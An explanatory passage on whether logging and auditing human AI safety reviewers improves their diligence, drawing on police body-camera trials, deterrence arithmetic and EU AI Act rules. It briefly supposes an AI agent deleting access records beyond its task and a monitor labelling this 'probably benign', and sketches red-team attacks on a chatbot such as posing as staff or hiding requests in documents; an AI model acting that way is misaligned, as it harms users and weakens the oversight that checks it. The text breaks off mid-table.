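# Does recording human AI safety reviewers improve their work?

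## Who checks AI systems, and why might recording them help?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems pay people to check them. Some read two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. Some try to make a model misbehave. Others read conversations or actions that a filter has flagged and decide whether anyone needs to act. Their decisions affect a model's training, its release and the response when something goes wrong. Some of this work is careless, with people skimming, guessing or accepting whatever the machine proposed.

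One proposed remedy is to record the reviewers. The employer logs the items each reviewer opened, the time spent, the decision, and perhaps the whole screen, then arranges an audit, in which another person or a program later checks the logged work. The hope is that reviewers who know about the log will work more diligently, which here means catching more faults and raising fewer false alarms, not working longer hours.

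Hardly anyone has directly tested whether recording AI safety reviewers improves their work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, describes existing research as divided between controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks and conceptual argument, with little on how people oversee AI at work. Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from other occupations, especially policing. How well it applies to AI reviewers depends on what they do and how recording could change their work.

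### Raters, red-teamers and safety reviewers

A reviewer is anyone a company pays or appoints to check an AI system's outputs or conduct. Reviewers do some very different jobs.

A rater scores, compares or labels outputs, usually to produce data for training or evaluation. For example, a user might ask whether two common medicines are safe together. A careful rater compares two answers, looks up the interaction, finds that one answer has the dose limit wrong, and picks the other. A company collects many such choices and uses them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer people preferred. A careless rater glances at both answers and picks the longer one. That is often the right choice anyway, and nothing in the finished dataset marks it as a guess.

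Careful raters can also produce bad labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled opinion on a question and construct one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The results therefore depend a good deal on whose answers a company keeps. But a log would do little to help a rater who is inconsistent despite trying hard.

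A red-teamer deliberately tries to make a model misbehave to find its faults. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines the practice as "structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems". A red-teamer might spend a day trying to get a bank's customer-service chatbot to reveal another customer's address. They might ask outright, pose as a member of staff, or hide the request in a document that the chatbot has to summarise. A careless red-teamer might paste in a dozen well-known attacks from the internet, see them all refused, and report that the chatbot is safe. A thorough red-teamer whose attacks all failed would file much the same report. The paper also reports a concern among researchers that red-teaming is sometimes a performance that does little to reduce risk.

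It is hard to say how much of that is due to effort. Results depend heavily on who does the testing, according to *Security practices in AI development* (2025), and repeating an exercise doesn't necessarily widen its coverage if the company assembles the team in the same way. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by expertise, from crowdworkers to specialists, and by size, from under 100 participants to 1,000 or more. Keeping a log might get crowdworkers to try harder, but it won't give them specialist knowledge, such as chemistry.

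A safety reviewer judges flagged conversations, agent actions or test results and decides whether to act on them. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks on its own, deletes a folder of access records during a routine clean-up. An automatic monitor flags the deletion and attaches the summary "probably benign". The reviewer should open the full transcript, find out whether the task called for the deletion, and escalate the case if it did not. A careless reviewer reads only the summary and clicks "benign", which is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

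*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, where someone formally signs off, from substantive review, where someone questions the evidence and reasoning. It cites repeated warnings in the literature that people who must review every output drift into ceremonial review when they have too much to do or when the output reads fluently. This can happen even to conscientious people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI output quickly.

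The size of the queue can also be close to arbitrary. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight configurations of OpenAI's older GPT-4o sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions into topics. Their accuracy barely differed, ranging from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, flagging any output with a score below 0.99 for referral to a human. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, or from about 11 questions to about 490. The referral was hypothetical and Yorke observed no reviewers, so the result doesn't measure how carefully reviewers work. It does suggest that anyone who reads a log of hurried decisions should ask who set the threshold before blaming the reviewer.

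### What a company can log

The most basic log contains a decision and a time. The most detailed logs come from continuous screen recording or from monitoring software, which some raters with the job title "AI tutor" have had to run on their computers. Each richer kind of log is enough to answer some questions about diligence but not others.

| What the company stores | What an auditor can learn | What remains open |
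|---|---|---|
| Decision and time | Pace, and how often the reviewer differs from colleagues | Whether the reviewer read anything |
| Items opened and time on each | Whether the reviewer opened the full transcript | Whether they read it or left it on the screen |
| Clicks, scrolling, keystrokes | Whether they reached the end | Whether they understood it |
| Written reason | Which facts the reviewer relied on | Whether the reason came before the decision or after it |
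| Screen capture | Nearly everything the reviewer did on that screen | What they were thinking, and what they did on another device |

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how raters read, using an interface that reveals text only as they move the mouse cursor over it, so that the cursor's path stands in for the path of the eye. The resulting dataset covers 1,000 pairwise comparisons with three raters on each. An auditor could use such a log to see that a rater never uncovered the second half of an answer, which a time stamp alone would not show. However, the interface makes people read in an unusual way, and they can still move the cursor over words without taking them in.

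The transcript of a red-teamer's session is already a fairly complete record of the attacks they tried. It doesn't show the attacks they never thought of, which are usually the ones that matter.

### Record, review, consequence

People use "recording" staff to cover three separate steps, and an employer can take one without the others. The employer records conduct. Someone then reviews the record. Finally, the employer responds with praise, a correction, retraining, lost pay, dismissal, or just an instruction to redo the case.

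In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on brain scans and radiologists decide what to do about it. Oversight software stores the diagnoses, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. If the senior radiologist has no time for audits, the hospital still pays for the software and storage and can truthfully say it records every diagnosis, but nobody checks the decisions. If the audits happen but nobody hears about them, the junior radiologists have no more reason to change how they work than before.

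Studies of "monitoring" may test different things. A study of people who only know that they are being recorded tests the first step, plus whatever they imagine about the other two. A study in which supervisors check a sample of work every week and dock pay tests something much stronger. There is no reason to expect the same result from both.

### Four ways a record might make people careful

The most familiar mechanism is deterrence. A reviewer tempted to skip a check weighs the chance of getting caught and decides against it. Deterrence requires that all three steps work, or at least that the reviewer believes they do.

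Recording may also make people more self-aware. Someone who knows that a recorder is on may start to see their own conduct from outside and judge it by their own standards, even if nobody watches the recording. This effect would probably appear immediately, and it might fade as the person gets used to the recorder.

Recorded reviewers may also expect to have to justify their decisions. A safety reviewer who must explain to a colleague why deleting a folder was harmless has a reason to check that it was. This could improve reviewers' thinking, because they look for objections in advance. It could also push them towards whatever is easiest to defend, such as escalating everything. That would catch more faults but also raise more false alarms, and diligence involves both catching faults and avoiding false alarms.

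Feedback improves reviewers' work by teaching them what they missed, even without a threat of punishment. Safety reviewers seldom find this out, because nobody returns to a case after it closes. An audit that sends missed cases back to reviewers lets them learn from those cases. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers interpret what they see, and a lack of feedback among the causes of declining expertise. If most of the benefit of recording comes from feedback, it should build slowly, and an audit whose results only managers see should have almost no effect.

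### The deterrence sum

Deterrence is the one mechanism that lends itself to arithmetic. The approach goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, and it treats carelessness as a choice with costs and benefits. Let

- c be what the reviewer saves by skipping a check (time, effort or pay),
- p be the fraction of cases that the company audits,
- d be the probability that an audit spots a skipped check,
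- F be the penalty when it does.

A reviewer who skips gains c for certain and loses F with probability p × d. Skipping does not pay when

p × d × F > c.

Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes, which the reviewer values at $10, and the penalty for a detected skip is $200. If audits detect half of the skipped checks they examine (d = 0.5), each audited skip costs the reviewer $100 on average, so the company has to audit more than 10% of cases to deter skipping. If audits detect only one in ten (d = 0.1), the average cost falls to $20 and the company has to audit more than half.

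| Chance that an audit spots a skipped check | Audit rate to exceed, penalty $200 | Audit rate to exceed, penalty $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.05 | no rate is enough | 20% |

In the bottom row, where the penalty is smaller, even auditing every case only brings the reviewer to the point of indifference. More logging of the same kind will not help a company in that position, which needs more accurate audits or larger penalties.

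The same calculation can give a very different result for a rater. Suppose that skipping saves 30 cents an item, and that the penalty is the loss of a contract worth $300. With d at 0.1, auditing slightly more than 1% of items is enough to deter skipping. These figures are invented, but it is plausible that light auditing works well when skipping a check saves little and the worker has future income to lose.

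Two refinements make the picture less cheerful. The formula takes it for granted that a penalty follows every detection. If managers act on only half the cases that auditors find, the expected penalty halves and every audit rate in the table doubles. Audits also make mistakes in the other direction. Let e be the probability that an audit wrongly accuses someone who did the check. The diligent reviewer now pays c and still risks p × e × F, so skipping stops paying only when

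p × (d − e) × F > c.

With d = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the required rate in the original example rises from 10% to 12.5%, which is tolerable. With d = 0.1 and e = 0.1, no rate works, because the audit can't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. This is a real danger in AI review, where a reviewer who read the transcript carefully and found nothing enters the same "benign" verdict as one who never opened it.

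The calculation also applies only if the reviewer knows roughly what p, d and F are and skips on purpose. A reviewer whose attention drifts in the fourth hour of a dull queue has not chosen to skip anything. Penalties do little to prevent such lapses, and shorter shifts may do more.

### Why it might backfire

Economists have long had reasons to doubt that more control produces more effort. One is that control can crowd out people's own motivation. Many people work carefully because they take pride in their work or feel that their employer trusts them. They may take recording as a sign that this trust is gone, and respond by doing only what the log can verify. In a hypothetical group of 100 reviewers, 80 would be careful without logging. Logging makes 10 of the other 20 careful but leads 15 of the 80 to do only what the log can verify, leaving the company with 75 careful reviewers instead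 of 80.

The other doubt concerns jobs with several parts. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described what economists call the multitask problem. If an employer can measure only some parts of a job and rewards those, workers shift effort towards them and away from the rest. Sometimes the employer does better by not tying rewards to any part of the job. AI review fits this description fairly well. Time per item and agreement with other raters are easy to log, but it is hard to log whether a rater noticed that a plausible answer was subtly wrong, and a rater who notices may end up disagreeing with all the others. If a company penalises short viewing times, raters may leave the answer open while they do something else in another window. Changing the record without improving the work is known as gaming.

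Recording could still work under either theory. It can only crowd out goodwill that reviewers already have, and an anonymous rater paid per item may have little towards the company. The multitask problem shrinks as the measure gets closer to what the employer wants. Seeded cases, which are test items with a known right answer mixed unmarked into the ordinary queue, provide such a measure.

### What the law requires companies to log

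The European Union's AI Act sets rules for logs and human overseers of systems it classes as high-risk, but requires less recording of people than one might expect.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These records are meant to help identify risky situations and monitor the system, so they mostly cover the machine. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, is the exception. Its logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

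That last item refers to a duty in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a wrong match may harm people most in those fields. Article 14 also requires high-risk systems in general to be designed so that overseers can understand, override and stop them, and can stay aware of automation bias.

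According to *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, it could be enough for the system's logs to automatically record the two people's separate verifications. Both may come from the same organisation, and one may be the person who operates the system. Such a log shows who confirmed a match, but not whether either person looked at the faces for more than a second. Having two names may also weaken each person's sense of duty. When Gaube and colleagues worked through the case of an AI hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between its two designated overseers.

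Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to competent people with training, authority and support. They must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The article does not require deployers to log how long an overseer spent on a case or what they read. The privacy professionals' association IAPP advises deployers that evidence of oversight means a named reviewer, their decision authority, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally, and that an organisational chart proves nothing about oversight. This sensible advice goes beyond the wording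 of the Act.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. It did not change the wording of the three articles. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

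Article 14 covers oversight while a system is in use. Raters who label training data and red-teamers who attack a model before release work earlier, so the duty to name verifiers does not apply to them. For most reviewers, then, the employer decides whether to log their work.

### Why look at the police?

Police body-worn cameras are the best-studied case of recording people at work to improve their conduct. Like a safety reviewer, a patrol officer makes judgement calls that a supervisor rarely sees. The camera stores footage, but a supervisor may never watch it, and it may have no consequences. Police forces have also differed over who decides when the camera runs. Most importantly, researchers have tested the cameras in randomised trials, though their results conflict.

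The comparison with police officers is imperfect. A citizen who notices an officer's camera may also calm down, so a drop in violence could come from either person's behavior. Raters work with text and have no citizen in front of them, so recording them would not reproduce any effect that came from the citizen.

Police misconduct is also often an act, such as a blow or an insult, that shows up on video. The person on the receiving end may complain, so the supervisor knows which part of the footage to watch. A reviewer's misconduct is usually an omission, such as not opening a transcript or not trying an attack. It leaves no obvious moment to look for, and there is rarely a complainant. In the deterrence sum, d is therefore probably lower for reviewers than for officers, and the effect of cameras on police would overstate what the same auditing effort could achieve on AI review. An officer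 without a camera may also leave no record beyond a written report, whereas reviewers already work in software that stores their decisions, so recording them would mean keeping a more detailed log.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people, shifts or teams to work with or without recording. If officers volunteered for cameras instead, those who did might already be more careful than the rest. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so a large later difference is probably due to the recording.

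Chance affects the result of any trial, and a confidence interval shows how much uncertainty it leaves. In a hypothetical trial, a group of recorded reviewers and a group of unrecorded reviewers each see 100 faulty outputs. The recorded group catches 72 and the unrecorded group 68, a difference of 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points worse to about 17 points better for the recorded group. (Researchers compute such intervals by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study.) Because the interval includes zero, this is a null result, a finding of no detectable effect.

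This trial cannot rule out an improvement of 15 points, which would be well worth having, so it doesn't show that recording has no effect. If each group had seen 2,500 faulty outputs and caught the same proportions, the interval would have run from 1.5 to 6.5 points, which would be fairly clear evidence of a small benefit. Both calculations treat every judgement as independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow when one reviewer makes hundreds of judgements. A null result suggests that any effect is probably small if the interval around zero is narrow, but with a wide interval it shows little more than that the study was too small.

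## What did the trials of police body cameras find?

The first randomised trial of police body cameras found that they roughly halved the use of force. Larger trials then found no effect on average. More recently, a trial in Brazil found a reduction of about 60%, and its researchers argue that earlier trials missed an effect because of how they compared officers.

### Rialto and the 90% figure

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) describes the first trial, which ran for 12 months in Rialto, California, with 54 officers. The researchers randomly assigned 988 shifts, rather than individual officers, to be worked with or without cameras that recorded all contacts with the public. Force was about twice as likely on the shifts without cameras. The researchers counted all force, whether reasonable or excessive, so the result doesn't show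 how much of the difference was misconduct.

It is unclear how firm this result is. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime programmes, calls the difference statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. *De-escalation technology* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the later Brazilian trial, calls it barely significant at the 10% level, which would mean that chance alone produces such a difference almost one time in ten. Researchers usually require at most one in twenty.

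Complaints during the trial were 90% lower than in the year before, falling from 0.7 to 0.07 per 1,000 contacts. This is the more famous result, and RAND's *Investigating the Effects of Body-worn Police Cameras* quotes President Barack Obama citing a drop of "nearly 88%" in an article on criminal justice reform. But CrimeSolutions reports no significant difference in complaints between camera shifts and control shifts. The before-and-after comparison lacks the benefit of random assignment, so anything else that changed in Rialto that year could have contributed to the drop.

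The comparison may understate the cameras' effect, because the same officers worked both kinds of shift and could have carried better habits from recorded shifts into control shifts. This is a form of spillover, a term more often used for the influence of recorded people on unrecorded colleagues. The title of Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues' *Contagious Accountability* (2016), a later multi-site trial on complaints, describes this idea. Equal complaint rates on both kinds of shift would not confirm it, because they would occur whether cameras improved conduct everywhere or did nothing. Strong spillover also fits poorly with the Rialto result that force was twice as likely on control shifts.

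### Ten trials with no average effect

*Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) reports ten trials that repeated the Rialto design with eight police forces. The trials covered 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. On shifts with cameras, every officer had to wear one, keep it running throughout, and tell members of the public that it was recording. The protocol allowed a few exceptions, such as conversations with informants.

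On average, cameras made no detectable difference to the use of force. The standardised difference, which is the gap between the two groups divided by the usual variation in the outcome, was 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.089 to 0.130. Positive numbers mean more force on shifts with cameras, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. This would be a fairly informative null result if cameras had the same effect everywhere.

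However, results varied widely between sites. Force was lower on camera shifts at three sites and higher at the other seven. One small site recorded 25 uses of force on camera shifts and 53 on control shifts, another recorded 53 and 26, and a third recorded 363 on each. The researchers combined the sites using a method that assumes a single true effect, which is doubtful when results vary this much, so the interval is probably too narrow. Some of the variation may reflect how much officers in each force decided for themselves when to record.

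The trials also found 15% more assaults on officers during camera shifts than during control shifts, or about 25 per 1,000 arrests compared with 22. This result gave the paper its title, but the difference is no longer significant without the two smallest sites, which together recorded seven assaults on camera shifts and one on control shifts. The figures also depend on officers reporting assaults, and an officer may be more willing to report one that is on video.

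### Washington, DC

The largest of these trials assigned cameras to individual officers. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, 2019) worked with the police department in Washington, DC, as it introduced cameras district by district. A lottery gave cameras to 1,189 officers and left 1,035 without. The researchers published their analysis plan before obtaining the outcome data. Their main analysis compared officers with and without cameras over 212 days, among the 1,922 who worked in the city's seven districts.

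Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 in the control group, but the cameras made no detectable difference to conduct. The best estimate was that they led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year. The standard error was 87, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 97 fewer to 245 more. For complaints, the estimate was 57 more, with a standard error of 41 and an interval from about 23 fewer to 137 more.

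These intervals are consistent with a modest benefit. A halving of force, as in Rialto, would fall outside the interval if officers without cameras used force more than about 200 times per 1,000 officers a year.

Yokum and colleagues considered several reasons for the null result. The simplest is that cameras don't change behaviour, perhaps because people in a tense encounter pay no attention to them or officers get used to them. They also checked four ways a real effect might have been absent or hidden.

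Washington may be unusual. The lottery ran separately in each of its seven districts, so the trial amounted to seven small experiments, and none found a significant effect. This is some reassurance, but the districts all belong to one department, with the same leadership and rules, so these results can't show what would happen in a different police force.

Another possible explanation is spillover, in which officers with cameras may have improved the conduct of those without them. About a third of calls involved only officers with cameras, a third involved only officers without them, and a third involved both. If spillover had improved everyone's conduct, force and complaints should have fallen in both groups after the cameras arrived, but the researchers found no such change in either group. This check is useful, but it is a before-and-after comparison, so it has the same weakness as Rialto's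 complaint figure.

Body cameras might also have had little effect because bystanders' phones and security cameras were already recording many encounters. The researchers looked at force at night, when other cameras are less likely to capture an encounter, and again found no effect, though they had not planned this analysis in advance. Finally, officers might not have switched their cameras on. On 98% of days in 2016, the department averaged at least one video per call that involved an officer assigned a camera. That makes widespread refusal unlikely, but some calls could still have had no video if others had several.

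### A large fall in Santa Catarina

In 2018 the military police of Santa Catarina, a state in southern Brazil, ran a three-month trial of body cameras in five precincts. The military police are the state's ordinary force for patrolling the streets and answering emergency calls. Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Technology*, assigned cameras to 150 officers by lottery and left 295 without. On two randomly chosen days a week, known as blackout days, officers starting a shift received no cameras.

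The researchers compared call-outs, not officers or shifts. Officers there usually work in pairs or larger groups, and a call-out counted as a camera call-out if at least one officer had drawn a camera in the lottery. About 58% of call-outs outside blackout days were camera call-outs. Dispatchers did not know who had a camera, so they could not favour officers with cameras for the easier jobs.

Officers reported using force in 0.69% of call-outs without a camera and 0.26% of those with one, a fall of 61%. An index that combined force with arrests, handcuffing and charges such as resisting the police fell by 47%. Arrests and handcuffing fell by 6% and charges by 28%, but neither fall was significant on its own.

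These large percentages come from small numbers of incidents. The earlier version of the paper, by Fetzer and colleagues, lists 5,461 control call-outs outside blackout days, so 0.69% is about 38 incidents. For the 7,803 camera call-outs, 0.26% is about 20. The main result is therefore based on perhaps 60 violent encounters, and it would have changed noticeably if a handful of them had ended differently.

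Cameras also affected paperwork, which is closer to what AI reviewers do. Officers left out basic information about the event in 47.3% of control call-outs. Cameras reduced this by only 2.8 percentage points, so well over 40% of reports were still incomplete. Officers recorded domestic violence in 1.6% of control call-outs, and cameras raised this by 1.1 points, or 69%. On blackout days, the reduction in force disappeared, but officers who normally wore cameras still filed fewer incomplete reports. It seems that being recorded can improve people's reporting habits even when nobody is recording them.

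The combined index fell by 51% on calls that dispatchers had classed as low-risk, but by only 9% on high-risk calls. High-risk calls made up only about 12% of the total, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. A real difference would make sense if cameras stop routine encounters from escalating but do little once someone has drawn a weapon.

Force fell significantly only when a junior officer wore the camera. Citizens see the same camera whoever wears it, so Barbosa and colleagues take this as a sign that police changed their own conduct, perhaps because junior officers worry more about their careers. If they are right, recording might most improve the work of reviewers who hope for promotion or a renewed contract. But call-outs where only senior officers wore cameras made up just 9% of the sample, and the difference between ranks was again not statistically distinguishable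 from zero. Senior officers also recorded less often, in 19% of their call-outs with cameras compared with 25% for junior officers.

Overall, only 24% of camera call-outs produced a recording. Officers had to record only when they dealt with a citizen, and many call-outs involved no such contact, but the researchers acknowledge that officers also had some discretion. The 61% therefore measures the effect of sending a camera to the scene, whether or not it ran. The police also reviewed videos and used them in training, and officers had reason to expect this.

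### Could the earlier trials have missed a real effect?

Barbosa and colleagues think so. They reanalysed their own data as if they had run a coarser trial. The 61% reduction shrank to 26.5% when they compared officers with cameras to officers without, and to about 16%, which was no longer statistically significant, when they compared camera days with blackout days.

The main reason they give is contamination. An officer in the control group, who has no camera, often works beside an officer with one. If the camera restrains both of them, the control officer's record also improves and the gap between the groups narrows, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

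A simple model shows how large the problem could be. Suppose that officers always work in pairs, that chance decides who works with whom, and that a single camera reduces the pair's use of force by a fraction r. If a share p of officers have cameras, all of a camera officer's calls include a camera, as do a share p of a control officer's calls. A trial that compares officers would then find a reduction of

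1 − (1 − r) / (1 − p × r).

| Share of officers with cameras | Pairs with at least one camera | Control officers' calls that include a camera | Reduction the trial finds when the true one is 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 56% | 33% | 51% |
| One half | 75% | 50% | 44% |
| Two thirds | 89% | 67% | 34% |

In the earlier version, Fetzer and colleagues went further and concluded that a comparison of officers would find only a quarter of the true effect, because giving cameras to half the officers puts at least one camera on about 75% of calls. This looks too pessimistic. The measured effect depends on the share of the control officers' calls that include a camera, which is half in this model. A true reduction of 61% would still show up as 44%, which a large trial should be able to detect. The model also predicts a reduction of 51% for Santa Catarina, where a third of the officers had cameras,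 but the researchers found 26.5%. Larger teams or chance may explain the difference.

The argument makes the Washington trial somewhat weaker evidence against cameras, though not evidence for them. If a third of calls there were mixed and a third involved only control officers, then roughly half of the control officers' calls included a camera, and the true effect would be about twice the measured one. The measured effect was an increase in force, so doubling it would give a larger increase. Doubling would also widen the interval, to between about 190 fewer and 490 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year.

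The argument works less well against the ten-trial study, where every officer on a camera shift was supposed to wear a camera, so officers without one should rarely have worked alongside someone who had one. In Santa Catarina, only a third of officers wore cameras even on camera days, which weakens any comparison between days. Officers in the ten-trial study could still have carried their habits between shifts, but the blackout days in Santa Catarina count against that, because the reduction in force disappeared immediately when the cameras were removed.

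Contamination would be easier to avoid in a trial of AI reviewers. Most reviewers work alone on separate items, so a recorded reviewer isn't present when an unrecorded one makes a decision. Reviewers may still talk to each other about what their employer checks.

### More conspicuous cameras

If cameras work by making people aware of them, more noticeable cameras should work better. *Behind the yellow sticker* (Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Miami Beach over six months. All the officers in the trial wore cameras, and a lottery decided which police units' cameras also had bright yellow stickers and a "VIDEO & AUDIO" logo. Neither group had to announce that they were recording, so the trial isolated the effect of the visual warning.

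Officers with stickers used force more often. The increase was larger when police started the encounter than when they responded to a call. The researchers suggest that drawing attention to a camera without explaining it can aggravate people.

A follow-up, Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues' *Body-worn camera footage analysis of use-of-force encounters* (2026), examined the video of all 48 recorded encounters in which officers used force. The researchers looked for procedural justice, which means treating people neutrally and respectfully, letting them speak, and showing good motives. Officers did this in about 53% of cases, with no significant difference between the groups, but those with stickers had more opportunities to do it and didn't take them. This may help explain the extra force. However, the researchers watched only encounters that ended in force, so they couldn't tell how often officers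 with stickers calmed someone down and avoided using it.

The Miami Beach result is weak evidence about recording AI reviewers, because it concerns how noticeable a camera is rather than whether there is one, and because much of the effect may have come from citizens. It does show how hard it is to isolate the officers' part in the other trials. If a camera makes officers more careful but irritates some of the people they meet, the two effects could cancel out in the figures on force.

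### What happens when reviewers pool the studies

Combining many studies should give a more precise answer than any single trial, provided that they measure roughly the same thing. *Research on body-worn cameras* (Lum, Stoltz and colleagues, 2019) described 70 studies without calculating a combined effect. In 2020, Cynthia Lum and colleagues published a statistical review of 30 studies through the Campbell Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews of social programmes. They found that cameras had no consistent effect on officers' use of force. Complaints tended to fall, but the reviewers could not tell whether officers were behaving better or citizens were reporting less.

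Later reviewers disagree about how to read the evidence. *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing* updated earlier reviews with newer and larger studies and found additional support for the idea that cameras may affect policing. Barbosa and colleagues cite it, along with Lum's review, as failing to detect an effect. Both descriptions can be fair if the combined estimate suggests a benefit but its confidence interval includes zero.

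*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), written for the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit research organisation, covered 18 American studies. The estimated effect of reforms was an 11% reduction in the use of force (with an interval from a 25% reduction to a 5% increase) and an 18% reduction in complaints (from a 39% reduction to a 12% increase). Neither result was statistically significant.

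These estimates combine cameras with other reforms. Only 10 of the 18 studies tested cameras, and the others tested reforms such as de-escalation training, limits on Tasers and education requirements for new officers. The review gives no separate figure for cameras. Its closest estimate is for policies as opposed to training, since 10 of the 13 policy studies concerned cameras. That estimate was a 16% reduction in force and complaints combined, and its interval also included zero. The review covered only the United States, so it left out the Santa Catarina trial.

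Jefferys and colleagues also compared studies in which officers volunteered with studies in which they had to take part. Force and complaints fell by an average of 31% in the two volunteer trials, both of cameras, and by a non-significant 8% in the ten compulsory studies. The difference between these averages was not significant, and two trials are very few. Still, volunteers may be more willing to switch the camera on and to think about how they work. A company that tried out recording on willing reviewers might likewise see a larger benefit than it would get from other reviewers.

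### Who reports the force?

In Washington and Santa Catarina, the data on force came from officers' own reports. This makes the figures harder to interpret, because a camera could change what officers report as well as what they do. An officer who might otherwise have left a shove out of a report has good reason to include it when there is video.

Suppose a group of officers uses force 100 times a year and reports 70 of them. With cameras, the group uses force 80 times and reports 72. Force has fallen by a fifth, but the reported count has risen slightly. A researcher who sees only the reports would conclude that cameras don't reduce the use of force.

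Yokum and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure unreported force, but think it implausible that cameras greatly changed it while barely changing reported force. That is a reasonable guess, but the example shows how the two changes could offset each other. In Santa Catarina, better reporting would have made the fall in force look smaller than it was, so it can't account for the result. Barbosa and colleagues also cite a non-randomised study in São Paulo that found similar reductions using independent measures of police violence.

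Companies would have the same problem if they judged recorded reviewers by how many mistakes they admitted, because a higher number could mean either worse work or more honesty. They could avoid this by counting reviewers' errors on seeded cases, where the right answer is already known.

### Existing scrutiny and room to improve

The night-time check in Washington does not entirely rule out that phones and security cameras were already putting police under much of the scrutiny that body cameras would provide. If they were, a more detailed log might also do little for AI reviewers, whose software already stores their decisions.

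In Santa Catarina, cameras also reduced the combined index nearly five times as much, in absolute terms, in areas where officers had used more force before the trial. Unlike the patterns for rank and risk, this difference was statistically significant. It could help explain why a trial in Brazil found larger effects than one in Washington, but the two places differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one of them. For AI companies, this suggests that recording may help most where many reviewers skip checks, and do little for a team that is already careful.

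### Why fewer complaints need not mean better conduct

To file a complaint, someone has to feel badly treated and think complaining is worth the trouble, and cameras can affect both. People with false or exaggerated complaints may drop them when they learn there is video. Some with valid complaints may also give up because they expect the police to control the footage and interpret it in the officer's favour. Others may complain more readily because they have evidence, so complaints could rise even if conduct stays the same or improves.

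Complaints can fall even if officers' behavior doesn't change. For example, if officers handle 20 of 1,000 encounters badly, 2 of those 20 lead to complaints, and there are 2 unfounded complaints, the total is 4. After the cameras arrive, officers still handle 20 encounters badly, but only one leads to a complaint, and the unfounded complaints stop. Complaints fall by 75%, from 4 to 1.

Counting only the complaints that investigators uphold leaves few cases to compare, because Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland note that this share is often 10% or less. Video may also change the share by making complaints easier to prove or dismiss. A company would face the same difficulty if it judged its raters by how often engineers queried their labels. Engineers who knew the raters were recorded might trust the labels more and query fewer of them, even if the labels were no better.

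## Does it matter who decides when recording starts?

Police use of force fell at some of the ten trial sites and rose at others, possibly because some officers could choose when to record. Selective activation means recording only some of one's conduct, by choosing when the recorder runs or which channel to use. A camera that officers can leave off does little to deter them, so selective activation might explain why cameras so often seem to have no effect. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because none of the main studies randomly assigned which officers had the choice.

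### Three groups of sites

In *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed the ten trials, sorting the sites by how well officers had followed the rules. These required officers to record every encounter from its start on camera shifts and to leave the cameras behind on control shifts.

The researchers judged compliance partly from what police forces told them, and some forces said that officers were deciding for themselves when to record. They also checked metadata, the automatic record of when each camera had run. They counted a control shift as noncompliant if it had at least one minute of footage, and a camera shift as noncompliant if it had none, since a patrol officer would almost certainly meet someone during a shift.

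| What officers did | Sites | Officers | Force on camera shifts compared with control shifts | Standardised difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules on both kinds of shift | 3 | 160 | 37% lower | −0.346 (−0.614 to −0.077) |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, followed the rules on control shifts | 3 | 315 | 71% higher | 0.392 (0.136 to 0.647) |
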